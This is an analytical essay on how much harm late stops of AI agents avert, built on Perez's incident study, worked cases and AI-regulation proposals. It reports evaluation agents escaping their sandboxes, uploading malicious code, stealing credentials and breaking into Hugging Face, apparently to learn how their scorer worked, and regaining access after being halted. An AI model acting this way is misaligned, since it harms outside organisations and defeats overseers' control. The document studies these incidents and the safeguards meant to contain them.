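To separate the two explanations, a developer could plant a harmless error in one agent's records and log when each of the other agents first repeated it and what that agent had read beforehand. The developer could then run the same test with messages between agents blocked. Any errors that still appeared would have arisen independently, and the logs from the first run would give estimates of d and R. The developer would have to repeat both runs many times because luck matters so much at the start of a cascade. A test with 20 agents would still be weak evidence about a network of thousands, where each agent may have far more others to mislead.

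## What harm continues after the system has stopped?

Harm can keep growing after a company has completely halted its AI agent, even if no other copies are running and no error is spreading between systems. The agent may have sent instructions that other systems have yet to carry out, or left something behind, such as a program or a stolen password. Whatever it damaged may take time to repair, and people have to do without the useful work it was doing.

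| Source of harm | With the payment agent | What reduces it besides the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions already sent | A wrong payment is due to leave at noon | Someone cancels it at the bank |
| Things left behind | A wrong account number stays in the supplier records | Someone finds and corrects it before the next payment run |
| Damage that takes time to repair | An unpaid supplier can't buy materials | Quick repayment, or a loan in the meantime |
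| Loss of the service | Nobody pays the genuine invoices | Staff who can still pay by hand |

In the averted-share formula, the loss of service belongs to C, because the stop itself causes it. The rest is residual harm, R.

### Instructions still waiting

Suppose that in the 16 minutes it ran before the halt at 9:16, the payment agent set up 20 of its wrong payments to repeat every month, at $500 each. The agent never runs again, but a month later another $10,000 leaves the account. If nobody checks the bank's list of scheduled payments for a year, the company loses $120,000 in repeat payments.

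How much harm continues after a stop depends partly on where the company stops the system. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agentic system, from the model down to the power supply, but none of these stops undoes what the agent has already done elsewhere. If the company stops the model, the program around it may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the company blocks one tool, the program may retry or find another route. Cutting the power ends all activity on the machine, but it can corrupt the logs, and then nobody has a reliable list of what the agent sent.

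The company therefore needs a record of outgoing instructions that the agent can't alter and that survives the halt. It also needs a separate way to cancel those instructions. If the administrator stops the agent by revoking the only login that can recall payments, the payments already sent become harder to recall.

The bank could also check a payment's authorisation twice, when the agent submits it and again when the money is due to leave. Revoking the agent's access at 9:15 would then block every payment still in the queue. That would include the correct ones, so somebody would have to sort through the blocked payments before the suppliers started charging late fees.

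### A reactor that had already shut down

What a system leaves behind can do more harm than the system did before it stopped. Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear power station on Japan's Pacific coast, is an extreme example. When an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, its three running reactors shut down automatically, as designed, but their cores still melted.

Shutting down a reactor ends the chain reaction that splits uranium atoms, but the fragments of atoms already split are radioactive and continue to give off heat. By a standard engineering approximation, a reactor that has been running for a year still produces about 6% of its full heat just after shutdown, about 1% an hour later and about 0.5% after a day. Unit 1, the smallest of the three, produced 1,380 megawatts of heat at full power, which gives:

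| Time after shutdown | Approximate heat in unit 1 |
|---|---|
| Just before | 1,380 megawatts |
| Seconds | 80 megawatts |
| One hour | 15 megawatts |
| One day | 6.5 megawatts |

Even 6.5 megawatts can boil away about ten tonnes of water an hour. Pumps have to keep replacing that water or carrying the heat away, and most of them need electricity. The earthquake had cut the station's outside power supply, and within an hour a tsunami flooded most of its emergency generators.

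The three reactors stopped at practically the same moment, so their stopping times can't explain why their cores failed days apart. Unit 1 lost its cooling almost at once, and its fuel began to melt that evening. Cooling continued at unit 3 until 13 March and at unit 2 until 14 March. At Fukushima Daini, a few miles to the south, four more reactors shut down in the same earthquake. One outside power line there survived, workers restored the damaged cooling systems, and no core melted.

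The shutdown still helped. It removed about 99% of the heat within an hour, and without it the fuel would have melted much sooner. But melting has a threshold, like the injury to a person trapped in an escalator, and the remaining 1% of the heat was enough to cross it. A faster shutdown would have changed almost nothing, but it would have helped to have cooling that could run for days without outside power, or generators where the water couldn't reach them.

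### A package that other people installed

Software can leave a hazard behind too, possibly on computers that the agent's operator doesn't know about. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how this happened during a test of Claude Mythos 5. The model's task was to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of text. It was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

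In the test environment, the model found instructions telling the fictional company's new developers to install a software package from PyPI, a public registry for Python software. No such package existed. The model created one with that name, put malicious code in it and uploaded it to the real PyPI, expecting the fictional company's machines to install it.

The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it before PyPI's automatic security systems removed it. Anthropic did not know at the time that the package was there.

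One of the 15 systems was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The hidden code sent the company's credentials to a collection point that the model had set up, and the model used them to get into more of the company's systems.

Halting the model just after the upload would have prevented this further intrusion, which required new actions by the model. It wouldn't have prevented any of the 15 installations, because PyPI would have kept offering the package. PyPI prevented further installations by removing the package, but that couldn't delete the code from systems that had already run it or make the stolen credentials useless.

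At the same average rate, a package left up for a day would have reached 360 systems. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the early downloads came from automated scanners, which may examine each new package only once. Even so, an outside organisation limited the damage with its own general malware control, while the agent's operator did not know there was anything to stop.

Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July 2026 and halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, and it notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In the most serious incident, the model Claude Opus 4.7 had taken credentials from a company and gained access to several hundred rows of live data.

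Stolen credentials work until they expire or their owner changes them, and an owner who doesn't know about the theft has no particular reason to do so. This kind of harm can therefore continue until the victim finds out, which may be long after the halt. Anthropic sent the notices four days after halting its tests, but the victims had been exposed since the intrusions. Credentials that expire after an hour would have limited the exposure even if nobody noticed the theft. Installed code is harder to find because somebody has to search each machine.

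### Seventy-eight minutes to stop, days to repair

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. No AI agent was involved, but the case makes it unusually easy to distinguish the value of stopping from the value of repair. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the update as part of the company's regular operations, meant to gather data on possible new threats. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024), it affected machines that had a recent version of the company's software, were online during the 78 minutes between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC, and received the file.

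Doan and Day (2024) report in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* that Microsoft put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million. Computers that were switched off while CrowdStrike was distributing the update were spared, because the company had withdrawn it by the time they started.

Withdrawing the faulty update didn't repair the machines that had already crashed. A computer that stayed online long enough might download the corrected file, but others kept crashing before they could, and CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave separate steps for those. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) describes how Microsoft worked with CrowdStrike to automate the fix and gave customers instructions for restoring their machines.

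CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that by the evening of 24 July, the number of Windows sensors online (copies of its software on customers' machines) was more than 97% of the level before the update. By 29 July it was about 99%, within the usual weekly variation. These percentages overstate how quickly the crashed machines were repaired because they count every Windows machine running the software, including those that never crashed. The share of crashed machines back in service on 24 July must have been lower than 97%.

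If the average crashed machine was out of use for 24 hours, the total downtime was 204 million machine-hours. Even if all 8.5 million machines had crashed in the first second, only 11 million of those hours would have passed before the withdrawal. By this rough calculation, at least 94% of the downtime came after the withdrawal.

Both the stop and the repair work limited the residual harm, which is roughly the number of machines affected before the stop multiplied by the time each one takes to repair. If the update was reaching machines at a steady pace, withdrawing it after 39 minutes would have spared half of them and saved 102 million machine-hours. Halving the average repair time, from 24 hours to 12, would have saved the same amount. If most machines received the file in the first few minutes, an earlier withdrawal would have saved less, and faster repair would have reduced the harm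 more.

Long repairs can therefore make a quick stop more valuable, because each machine spared is also spared the wait.

### What users lose when the system is off

Stopping a useful system has a downside even if the system has done no damage. In June 2026, the US government effectively took Claude Fable 5 off the market three days after its release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June and barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after about 18 days.

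It is doubtful that this counts as a late stop. The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around some of the model's safeguards, but Anthropic says it knew of no harmful result. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, and The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reports a different account by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. He claimed that the government let Anthropic choose between fixing the problem and withdrawing the model, and that the company refused. On either account, the case is more useful for studying the downsides of a halt than what a halt prevents.

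The loudest complaints came from people who defend computer networks, about 100 of whom signed an open letter arguing that the order took the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* adds that attackers are exploiting newly reported flaws sooner and that many independent developers rely on AI coding agents to keep up. If an attacker exploits a flaw that a defender would have used the model to fix during those 18 days, restoring the model on day 19 doesn't undo the attack.

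Nobody seems to have measured how often that happened. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* uses Mozilla as an example of what defenders stood to lose. Mozilla's Firefox team used an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to identify 271 vulnerabilities, which it later fixed. That number doesn't measure what Fable 5's users lost, because Fable 5's safeguards blocked many security requests, including some that were probably harmless, making it less useful for this work than Mythos.

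Users also lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best alternative. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the company argued that weaker models could find the same flaws Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. If so, defenders could have used those models for that kind of task. Few businesses could have come to depend on Fable 5 in the three days it had been out. Switching off a model that hospitals had relied on for three years would do more harm.

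Some harm continued after the service returned. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Some users may not have come back. The Chinese company Zhipu AI released a competing model the day after the withdrawal and, according to The Next Web, cited the ban as evidence that customers couldn't rely on American models. A halt that drives users to a system with weaker safeguards may increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

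The halt would have disrupted fewer people if Anthropic had been able to identify the users covered by the order and let everyone else carry on. However, Peter Swire, a law and security expert quoted by Scientific American, thinks the government wanted to stop everyone. Restoring access in stages also shortens the disruption for some users. A group of US organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June, several days before Fable 5 returned to the public.

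### When the water doesn't come back

These harms are more serious when the system controls something that people can't do without. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent manages a country's energy supply and diverts electricity to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that provide most of the country's drinking water. After someone halts the agent, the plants take days to regain their capacity, and the population has no other water supply.

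The scenario is invented, though Perez notes that a cyanobacteria bloom shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in September 2026. The shutdown shows that many plants can fail together, but it isn't evidence about whether an AI agent would behave this way.

Suppose the plants need four days to restart and the country's tanks hold two days of normal use. If operators halt the agent after six hours, the plants are out of action for 102 hours and the taps are dry for the last 54. Halting it after one hour still leaves the taps dry for 49 hours. If the water authority instead limits everyone to 45% of normal use from the start, the tanks last almost 107 hours and the taps never run dry, even if the halt takes six hours. The halt is still necessary, because the plants can't restart while the agent is taking their electricity. But after the halt, most of the harm that can still be prevented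 depends on the tanks and the rationing plan.

Perez therefore wants the law to pair powers to stop AI systems with measures that contain and repair the harm when a stop fails or comes too late. He compares this to climate policy, which tries to reduce warming and also prepares for the warming that happens anyway. His second layer has several parts:

- Equipment that an agent controls should have a manual stop that anyone present can use without a password.
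- Hospitals, banks and utilities should have to maintain a minimum service during an AI-related interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing.
- Some actions should take effect only after a delay, so that a person can still cancel them.
- Institutions should keep offline copies of essential records where the agent can't reach them, and test that they can restore them.

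The minimum-service duty is the part that matters most for the desalination plants. Perez leaves the required level to rules for each sector, but he doesn't ask for normal service, which would often mean paying for a complete second system. Even a minimum is expensive to maintain. A hospital that uses AI to triage patients would need nurses who can still triage without it, and they will lose that skill if they practise only when the system fails. A utility that never has an interruption may also find it hard to justify paying for an unused fallback.

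Delaying a system's actions would help people cancel payments before they are sent, and offline copies would help them restore deleted records. Neither would do much for the security company whose scanner ran the malicious package, because the code had already run and no data needed restoring. The company needed someone to tell it which credentials to change.

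## What have late stops achieved in recorded AI incidents?

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is one of the best-documented AI incidents. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Agents taking the test got onto the internet, which OpenAI had meant to prevent, and broke into Hugging Face to look for material about the test. Both companies later published timelines, which together cover eight weeks when somebody could have stopped the agents. We can use them to estimate how much damage a stop at each point would have prevented.

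### The chances to stop

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) covers about 17,600 actions that the company's investigators recovered from logs. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks these actions down by day, and OpenAI's technical report gives most of the other dates.

| When (UTC) | What happened | Recovered actions by then |
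|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission | 0 |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the ExploitGym test, and they advise that it need not stop | 0 |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and take it offline | 0 |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests | 0 |
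| 9 July, 02:28 | Hugging Face's record of the agents' actions begins | 1 |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract data from Hugging Face's production systems | at least 4,914 (28%) |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The record ends as Hugging Face cuts the agents off | 17,613 (100%) |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that the agents were its own | 17,613 (100%) |

The zeros leave out the agents' activity inside OpenAI, because Hugging Face could recover only what the agents did in its own systems and in an outside service that they used as a base. A halt on 27 June would have been prevention for Hugging Face but a late stop for OpenAI, where agents had taken over the internal service the day before.

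On 27 June, an alert reached the on-call staff, who traced the activity to the right test and let it run. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but this is less reassuring given that they let the test run after an alert two weeks before it. Pausing the test would have delayed some results, so C was small, and even a slight chance of serious harm would probably have justified a pause. But the staff would have had to include harm to other companies in D, and the alert concerned only OpenAI's own network. With hindsight, OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

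The people who knew most also weren't in charge of the response. One team had noticed the agents' improvised message board in late May. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still didn't know about the board, or what communication between agents might mean, in early July.

The response of 5 July was a late stop. Staff took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the route the agents had used. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and by 00:06 on 8 July agents were on the internet again.

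The stop had closed one way out, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for another. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. It had also trained the main model involved to be highly persistent. An agent that rarely gives up on a task it can't finish has no obvious stopping point until its computing allowance runs out. If staff halt such an agent and restart it under much the same conditions, they prevent only the harm it would have done during the pause, which lasted about two days in this case.

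Aviation regulators treat the restart as a separate decision. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the model within days, before anyone had established the cause. Perez points out that the order set no date for the planes' return. The FAA lifted it twenty months later, after specifying the corrections that every aircraft needed before flying again.

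### A weekend inside Hugging Face

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems early on a Saturday and ran their own commands there that afternoon. In under 13 hours, they went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published the following Thursday, dates the detection to "earlier this week". If that means Monday, the agents went undetected all weekend. Of the recovered actions, 94% came before Monday began.

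The number of actions is a poor measure of harm. Fortune (2026) reports Hugging Face's finding that most actions failed and "went nowhere". The 3,779 actions on 9 July were largely preparation outside Hugging Face, whereas a few successful ones on the Saturday exposed live credentials. Still, the daily counts are the best available measure of how active the agents were, and they help estimate what would have happened without the cut-off.

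That estimate depends on when the activity would have ended on its own. OpenAI and Hugging Face both concluded that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions. On 12 July, agents downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from CyberGym, a related set of security tasks, but the next day they copied Hugging Face's source code. So getting the file didn't end the activity, perhaps because many agents were working on different tasks.

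The agents may also have had a different motive. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Perez quotes its conclusion that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the agents' work. An agent with that aim might have kept exploring long after it had the file.

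Without the cut-off, the agents' activity could plausibly have lasted until 19 July at the latest, when OpenAI began stopping the tests for reasons unrelated to Hugging Face. The agents took 12,699 recorded actions from 11 to 13 July, and by Monday the 13th their rate was about 1,900 a day. At that rate, they would have taken another 11,700 by 19 July, and the cut-off would have averted 48% of the combined total. But the daily rate had roughly halved on Sunday and again on Monday. If it had kept halving, only about 2,600 more actions would have followed, and the cut-off would have averted 17%. The rate of decline without intervention is also uncertain, because Hugging Face's defences may have caused some of the decline.

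Both percentages measure actions, but what the agents could have done with their access probably matters more. On 13 July they altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the company's software. Nobody merged the change, and it never reached production. Many people download models and software from Hugging Face, so successful tampering could have spread to its users in a cascade.

The company found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its reconstruction, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The cut-off ended dangerous access, but there is little evidence that the agents were about to use it destructively. The defenders could hardly have known this on the Monday, so they had to judge the stop by what the access made possible. By that standard, it was well worth making.

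### What the cut-off saved

The harm grew as the agents gained access to more systems. By the end they had run code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and collected credentials for its private network, cloud services, code repositories and messaging system. The cut-off stopped them from reaching more workers or collecting more credentials.

The stop could not remove the copies already made. According to OpenAI, agents downloaded four private code repositories, benchmark files and other internal data. They also stored some of this data in public places. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a threat-intelligence team describes finding two public repositories used for this. The team catalogued 544 items and retrieved 510 of them, including stolen files with contents largely intact.

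The uploads to those two repositories began about twelve and a half hours after the agents first extracted production data, and ended a day and a half before the cut-off. Hugging Face would have had to react by Saturday afternoon to prevent them all. A stop on Sunday would have been too late for these 544 items. As with the deleted databases, though, it would still have prevented the next irreversible loss, by keeping private the source code that was copied on Monday.

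The known harm to customers was small. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, lists five datasets that appear to relate to the test, along with operational data about search queries. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns against reading too much into such findings, since a review that finds no bulk copying in the logs doesn't prove that no data was taken. If investigators later find more copies, the estimate of harm before the cut-off rises and the estimated share of harm averted by the stop falls.

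The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the agents also used four accounts belonging to customers of four other services. They sent traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read from the other two. Hugging Face could not close any of these accounts.

The remaining harm came from credentials that the agents had already collected. Hugging Face had to replace these credentials as well as shut the agents out. OpenAI later found credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced at least two of them.

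Agents had left material in OpenAI's own systems that could be used to create administrator credentials. On 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended, agents running a different model found this material and regained administrator access to the internal service. Shutting down the first model would not have prevented this, because the material would have remained usable until someone found and disabled it.

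### Stopping agents whose owner nobody knows

Hugging Face ended the intrusion by cutting off the agents' access. It could do this without knowing whose agents they were, and without their cooperation, because it controlled the systems they were using. According to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a reconstruction from public traces, the agents had already ignored a warning from the company, so there was little point in asking them to stop.

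A victim can protect only itself in this way. At OpenAI the tests kept running for another six days. An alert arrived at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, at 17:37. Before the stop began, but more than two and a half hours after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took control of one of the underlying servers. The 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted later would have required it to pause the tests before either happened.

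OpenAI still hadn't connected its agents with the intrusion at Hugging Face. On 17 July it had contacted the company as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned that its own agents were the intruder. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in its own investigation, and Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them.

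The harm to Hugging Face had ended a week before the tests were stopped on 19 July, so the averted share of that stop is zero for Hugging Face. The stop did end the activity inside OpenAI. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down the jobs using that family of models, then found one more version of the model running and stopped it on 29 July.

It would be unwise to rely on victims to stop the system. Hugging Face used its own AI to detect and analyse the intrusion, but it is a technology company. As far as Anthropic could establish, the organisations its models broke into earlier in the year had noticed nothing. A small firm with no one watching its logs at the weekend would probably have noticed nothing either.

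### How often somebody makes a stop

Perez's study is the broadest attempt to find out how common such stops are. He took the May 2026 edition of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms that held 1,480 incidents, and set aside 80 to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified the remaining 1,400 independently. Perez settled their disagreements using rules he had fixed in advance and judged the hardest cases himself. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

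| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 | 6.3% |
| An order from a regulator or another part of government | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court order | 41 | 3.4% |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 | 2.8% |
| A technical cut-off acting in real time | 32 | 2.6% |

The kind of stop in the last row is the rarest and the closest to what most people mean by a kill switch. Most stops were decisions by institutions. For example, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its first racist posts in 2016, and California suspended the driverless-testing permit of the car company Pony.ai in 2021.

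For each incident without a stop, Perez also recorded whether one would have been possible. He found none in which stopping was impossible even in principle. In 340 cases a stop was available but nobody used it, and in 632 something needed for a stop was missing. The missing element was legal or institutional in 506 of those cases, such as an authority that could order a halt, and technical in the other 126.

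Stops were most common in incidents involving agentic systems. Perez classed 120 of the incidents as agentic, and 32% of these involved a stop, compared with 23% for systems that assist a human decision and 18% for the rest. Where an agentic system needed a stop that didn't exist, the gap was technical in 30 cases and legal in only five.

Those 30 cases support the view that developers need to build better stopping mechanisms, but they provide little evidence about agents like the one paying suppliers. Fifteen involved vehicles and eight involved robots. Only six involved software agents, which is far too few to draw any general conclusion about such agents.

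Of the 120 agentic incidents, 38 had a stop and 35 lacked the means or authority for one, which implies that in the remaining 47 somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. Unused stops therefore outnumbered missing ones, much as at OpenAI on 27 June. The 47 may be too high, because Perez's rules put many doubtful cases in the "available" group and his two models often gave different answers on whether a stop was available. Even so, the 30 technical gaps don't show that agents usually go unstopped because there is no mechanism for stopping them.

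### Uber's test cars and a mall's robots

In 2016, a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall, leaving the child with a scrape and minor bruises. The robot went back to its patrol, and within days the mall took its robots out of service. Perez's study records no stop in this case because, under its coding rules, "a withdrawal after a completed harm is not a stop".

In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Uber suspended its testing programme. The study records this as a stop. But in this case, as in that of the bruised child, the harm was already done when the organisation withdrew its machines.

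The two decisions are hard to reconcile. Neither case qualifies if a stop has to interrupt the harmful event that led to the report, but both do if it only has to interrupt the use of the system, which covers a longer period of risk. Perez describes the 241 stops as cases in which something "interrupted the deployment", which fits Uber, but he explains the robot's classification by saying that nothing interrupted the harm while it was occurring.

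Uber's suspension averted none of the harm to the pedestrian, so its averted share was zero. Its benefit was preventing harm that further test drives might have caused. Suppose a test fleet would cause one death every five years on average, with deaths occurring independently. A one-year suspension then has about an 18% chance of saving at least one life, by the same formula as for repeated deletions, 1 − e^(−0.2). This benefit is real, and a regulator might well insist on a suspension to get it, but it is preventive and should be counted separately from the benefit of stopping a car before a collision becomes fatal.

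The choice of definition could change the finding about agentic systems, because many of them are vehicles, and companies and regulators often suspend their use after a crash. If ten of the 38 agentic stops were like Uber's and Perez had applied his rule to them, the rate would fall from 32% to 23%, the same as for systems that assist a human decision. His published examples don't show how many of the 38 were like Uber's.

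It can also be unclear what stopped a system. The study credits a court with ending Robodebt, although the government had already stopped using the method at issue to raise debts.

### Why a count of stops doesn't measure the harm averted

Stopping more systems can avert less harm if the stops come late. For example, suppose two groups each have ten incidents, and each incident would cause $1 million of harm if left alone. Stopping two systems early in the first group, and averting 95% of the harm in each, would save $1.9 million. Stopping five systems near the end in the second group, and averting 5% in each, would save $250,000.

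Perez's data can't distinguish between these groups, because the study doesn't record when each stop took effect or how much harm had occurred by then. The grounding of every Boeing 737 MAX counts as one stop, and so does the suspension of Pony.ai's permit. The Hugging Face intrusion came too late for the May edition of the database. If Perez added it under the same rules, the cut-off would presumably count as one stop, as it would have if it had happened on the Saturday morning.

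Incidents without a stop also vary in how much a late stop could have helped. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry, killing the Tesla's driver. Stopping the car after the collision would have averted none of that harm, so the lack of a stop is not evidence about the value of late stops. The driver needed a car that recognised the lorry and braked before reaching it. A deepfake that stays online for a year also counts as an incident without a stop, but taking it down after the harm had begun could still have averted most of the harm.

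The database also omits the incidents in which late stops worked best. If a clerk halts an agent after two wrong payments and the bank returns the money, nobody is likely to report it. If 1,000 such cases were missing, adding them would raise the share of incidents with a stop from 20% to 56%. The database also omits harms that nobody notices, and adding those would lower the share. Nobody knows the size of either group. The database accepts near misses but doesn't label them consistently, so Perez couldn't analyse them separately.

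Uncertain coding also weakens the results, some more than others. The finding that most reported incidents involve no stop is fairly secure. The share without a stop rose from 80% to about 86% when Perez resolved contested cases the other way, and it was 83% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically. Perez acknowledges that the judgements about autonomy are weaker. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the answer in five, so both models can agree and still be wrong.

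The split between legal and technical gaps depends partly on a choice about how to classify harms. Perez classed harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms as legal gaps, reasoning that victims mainly lacked a right to have the content removed. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is the lack of software that can reliably screen such content in advance would class many of these harms as technical gaps.

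Even a rough estimate of what share of the harm the late stop averted in the Hugging Face intrusion depends on a detailed investigation of the company's logs, and it still involves guessing when the intrusion would have ended on its own. Most entries in the database rest on news reports, which seldom contain that kind of detail.

### Too small or too fast for the law

Perez argues that existing legal powers to stop a system are weakest when small harms need stopping before they add up, and when a catastrophe unfolds too quickly for a court or regulator to assemble evidence. In both cases, the difficulty is reaching a decision to stop the system after the harm has begun.

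A court can't order a halt if nobody sues, and nobody sues over small harms such as a billing agent overcharging a customer by 40 cents a month. Lawmakers can let victims act without going to court. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, for example, lets people depicted in intimate images without their consent require a platform to remove the images within 48 hours. But each victim must still find the image and request its removal, and the law doesn't stop the system that makes such images.

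When harm happens fast, 48 hours is a long time. At Hugging Face, a 48-hour deadline starting at the first extraction of production data would have expired early on the Monday, after about 94% of the recovered actions. A court would normally need longer, and it would also have needed a defendant, but nobody could name one until 20 July. The FAA took days to ground the 737 MAX, which was still fast enough to be useful. The two crashes had been more than four months apart, so the regulator had a good chance of acting before a third.

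Perez's argument is plausible, but his incident data support it only indirectly, because they record the type of harm and the autonomy of the system, not the size or speed of the harm. One of his own examples also suggests that the law can fail even when the harm is neither trivial nor fast and people are willing to bring cases. For years, US courts used COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, in decisions about bail and sentencing. Journalists documented its racial skew and defendants challenged it, but the courts that heard the challenges allowed its use to continue. Wisconsin's supreme court required only certain cautions.

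Warning signs may also appear well before a fast harm. The agents spent two and a half days inside Hugging Face, but OpenAI had been receiving signs of trouble since late May. A regulator that took ten days to reach a decision could have halted the tests before the break-in if it had started on 27 June. Someone at OpenAI would first have had to tell it about an alert that the company's staff had decided didn't require a stop.

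## Does damage limitation justify requiring a stop button?

A law requiring a stop button needs more justification than evidence that late stops reduce harm, because it may also change what companies are willing to deploy and may give officials the power to order a halt. Article 14 of the EU AI Act and the AI Kill Switch Act in the US both deal with stopping AI systems. Neither applies yet, so nobody can judge them by their results, but their wording shows when a stop could take effect and how much harm it might still prevent.

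### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14(2) says that human oversight of high-risk AI systems must aim to "prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Like ISO's definition of the emergency stop, this covers both sides of the bow tie: preventing harm and limiting it once it has begun. The paragraph gives particular weight to risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, which include risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity, so oversight supplements safer design.

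Paragraph 4(e) requires providers to supply a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe state matters because an abrupt halt can itself cause harm. Under the same paragraph, overseers must also be able to monitor the system and understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. A provider that supplied a button but no way to monitor the system would not meet these requirements.

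Article 14 sets no limit on how long detection or the halt may take. It also wouldn't apply to the supplier-payment agent, because paying invoices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Reclaiming welfare benefits is on the list, though a program as simple as Robodebt's income averaging might not count as AI under the Act.

These duties would have applied to most high-risk uses from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts.

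### Orders that come after the damage

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, separates the ability to stop a system from the power to order a stop. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. Companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year would have to keep the ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off particular accounts or all users, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules.

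DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. These could be worthwhile on weaker evidence than a full stop. Halting the slow payment agent was worthwhile if the alarm had more than a 2.3% chance of being real. If the company could save just as much by blocking only payments to new accounts, at a tenth of the cost, that threshold would fall to 0.23%.

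DHS could order a company to act once it had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

| Covered incident | Can it come before any harm? |
|---|---|
| Unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | No |
| Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down | Yes |
| The system hides a capability, intention or action from monitoring or a shutdown mechanism | Yes |
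| The system escapes control, for instance by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights | Yes |

An order based on the first row can avert only the damage beyond the first $100 million, so s can't exceed 1 − $100 million/H(T). The order can avert at most a third of the damage if the total would have reached $150 million without a stop, and at most 90% if it would have reached $1 billion. At its average rate of loss, Knight Capital's trading system would have passed the threshold in ten minutes. Officials would then have had to establish what had happened and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before issuing an order.

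Slow harm may never reach the threshold. The billing agent with the 40-cent overcharge would need 104 years to do $100 million of damage. The threshold also counts only deaths and economic damage, so Grok's 1.8 million sexualised images of women would not have met it unless someone could attribute enough economic damage to them.

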